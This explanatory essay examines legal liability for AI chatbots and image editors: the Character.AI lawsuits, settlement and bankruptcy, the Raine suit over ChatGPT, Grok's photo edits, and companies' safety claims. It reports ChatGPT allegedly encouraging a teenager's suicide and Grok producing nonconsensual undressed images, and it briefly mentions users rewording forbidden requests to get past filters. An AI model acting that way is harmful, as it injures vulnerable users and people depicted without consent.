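In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The distinction between design and ideas would help people suing over Grok, who can point to an edit button that accepted strangers' photographs without attacking any idea Grok expressed.

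The ruling did not establish that the app was defective. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and those of several other families, without disclosing the terms. The families presumably got something, and sooner than they would have at trial. But no jury decided what a careful company would have done, and the public did not hear Character.AI's executives testify in court.

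OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. More families sued that November. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued, among other things, that he had violated its terms of use. X also points to users' violations of its terms when defending Grok. This defense is more persuasive when an adult rewords a forbidden request until it works than when the user is a distressed teenager, because any maker of a popular chatbot should expect such teenagers to use it.

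Every court recognises a death as an injury, but the company can dispute whether its chatbot caused it. The cause is obvious when the harm comes from a fabricated image, so the argument is more likely to be about whether the law compensates that harm.

### What a judgment is worth

A plaintiff can also win against a company that has no money to pay damages. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. In early December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

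Bankruptcy normally stops lawsuits against the company while the court sorts out its debts. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with the other creditors. Suppose, generously, that the whole $32 million went to 20 families with claims of $10 million each:

$32 million ÷ $200 million = 0.16

Each family would get 16 cents for every dollar it was owed. The buyer generally gets the assets free of the old company's debts. Character.AI says its service will keep running, so the product may well continue after the company responsible for it is gone. This is one reason plaintiffs also sue wealthier companies connected to a product, as Garcia did with Google.

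SpaceX can pay far more than Character.AI could, so a court might set a penalty too low to change SpaceX's behavior. But nobody knows who owns many of the nudification apps, or whether those owners have any money. A law could require companies to carry insurance before they offer a tool that alters photographs of real people. Victims could then collect at least some compensation, and insurers would have their own reasons to check how well the tool's filter works.

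### Will companies promise less?

If states can punish a false safety claim, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make fewer claims. The company would replace "We block all such images" with "we take steps to reduce such images" and drop numerical limits. xAI removed both numerical limits from its framework in June 2026, which fits this pattern, although the company hasn't given legal risk as the reason. The FTC's investigation raises the same concern, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their safety work than most competitors, which gives investigators more to check.

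Outsiders would lose something if this happened, because reporters and researchers can test only definite claims.

The danger is smaller for statements about the present than for plans. X could have avoided Virginia's accusation by testing Grok before announcing that the problem was fixed, or by saying that the app and website still allowed such edits. Either would have been better for users. Promises about the future deserve more tolerance, since a company that changes its mind for good reasons and says so hasn't lied. Advertisers and business customers also ask for safety claims, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep making them.

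Legal claims about a product's design further reduce the advantage of staying silent. Under Oregon's theory, or in an ordinary negligence case, a company that had never mentioned safeguards would still have to explain why it released the tool without them. Lawmakers can also require disclosure, as California's SB 53 does for catastrophic risks. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish how often its image editor undresses people in photos, so a company can still protect itself from a deception claim on that subject by saying nothing.
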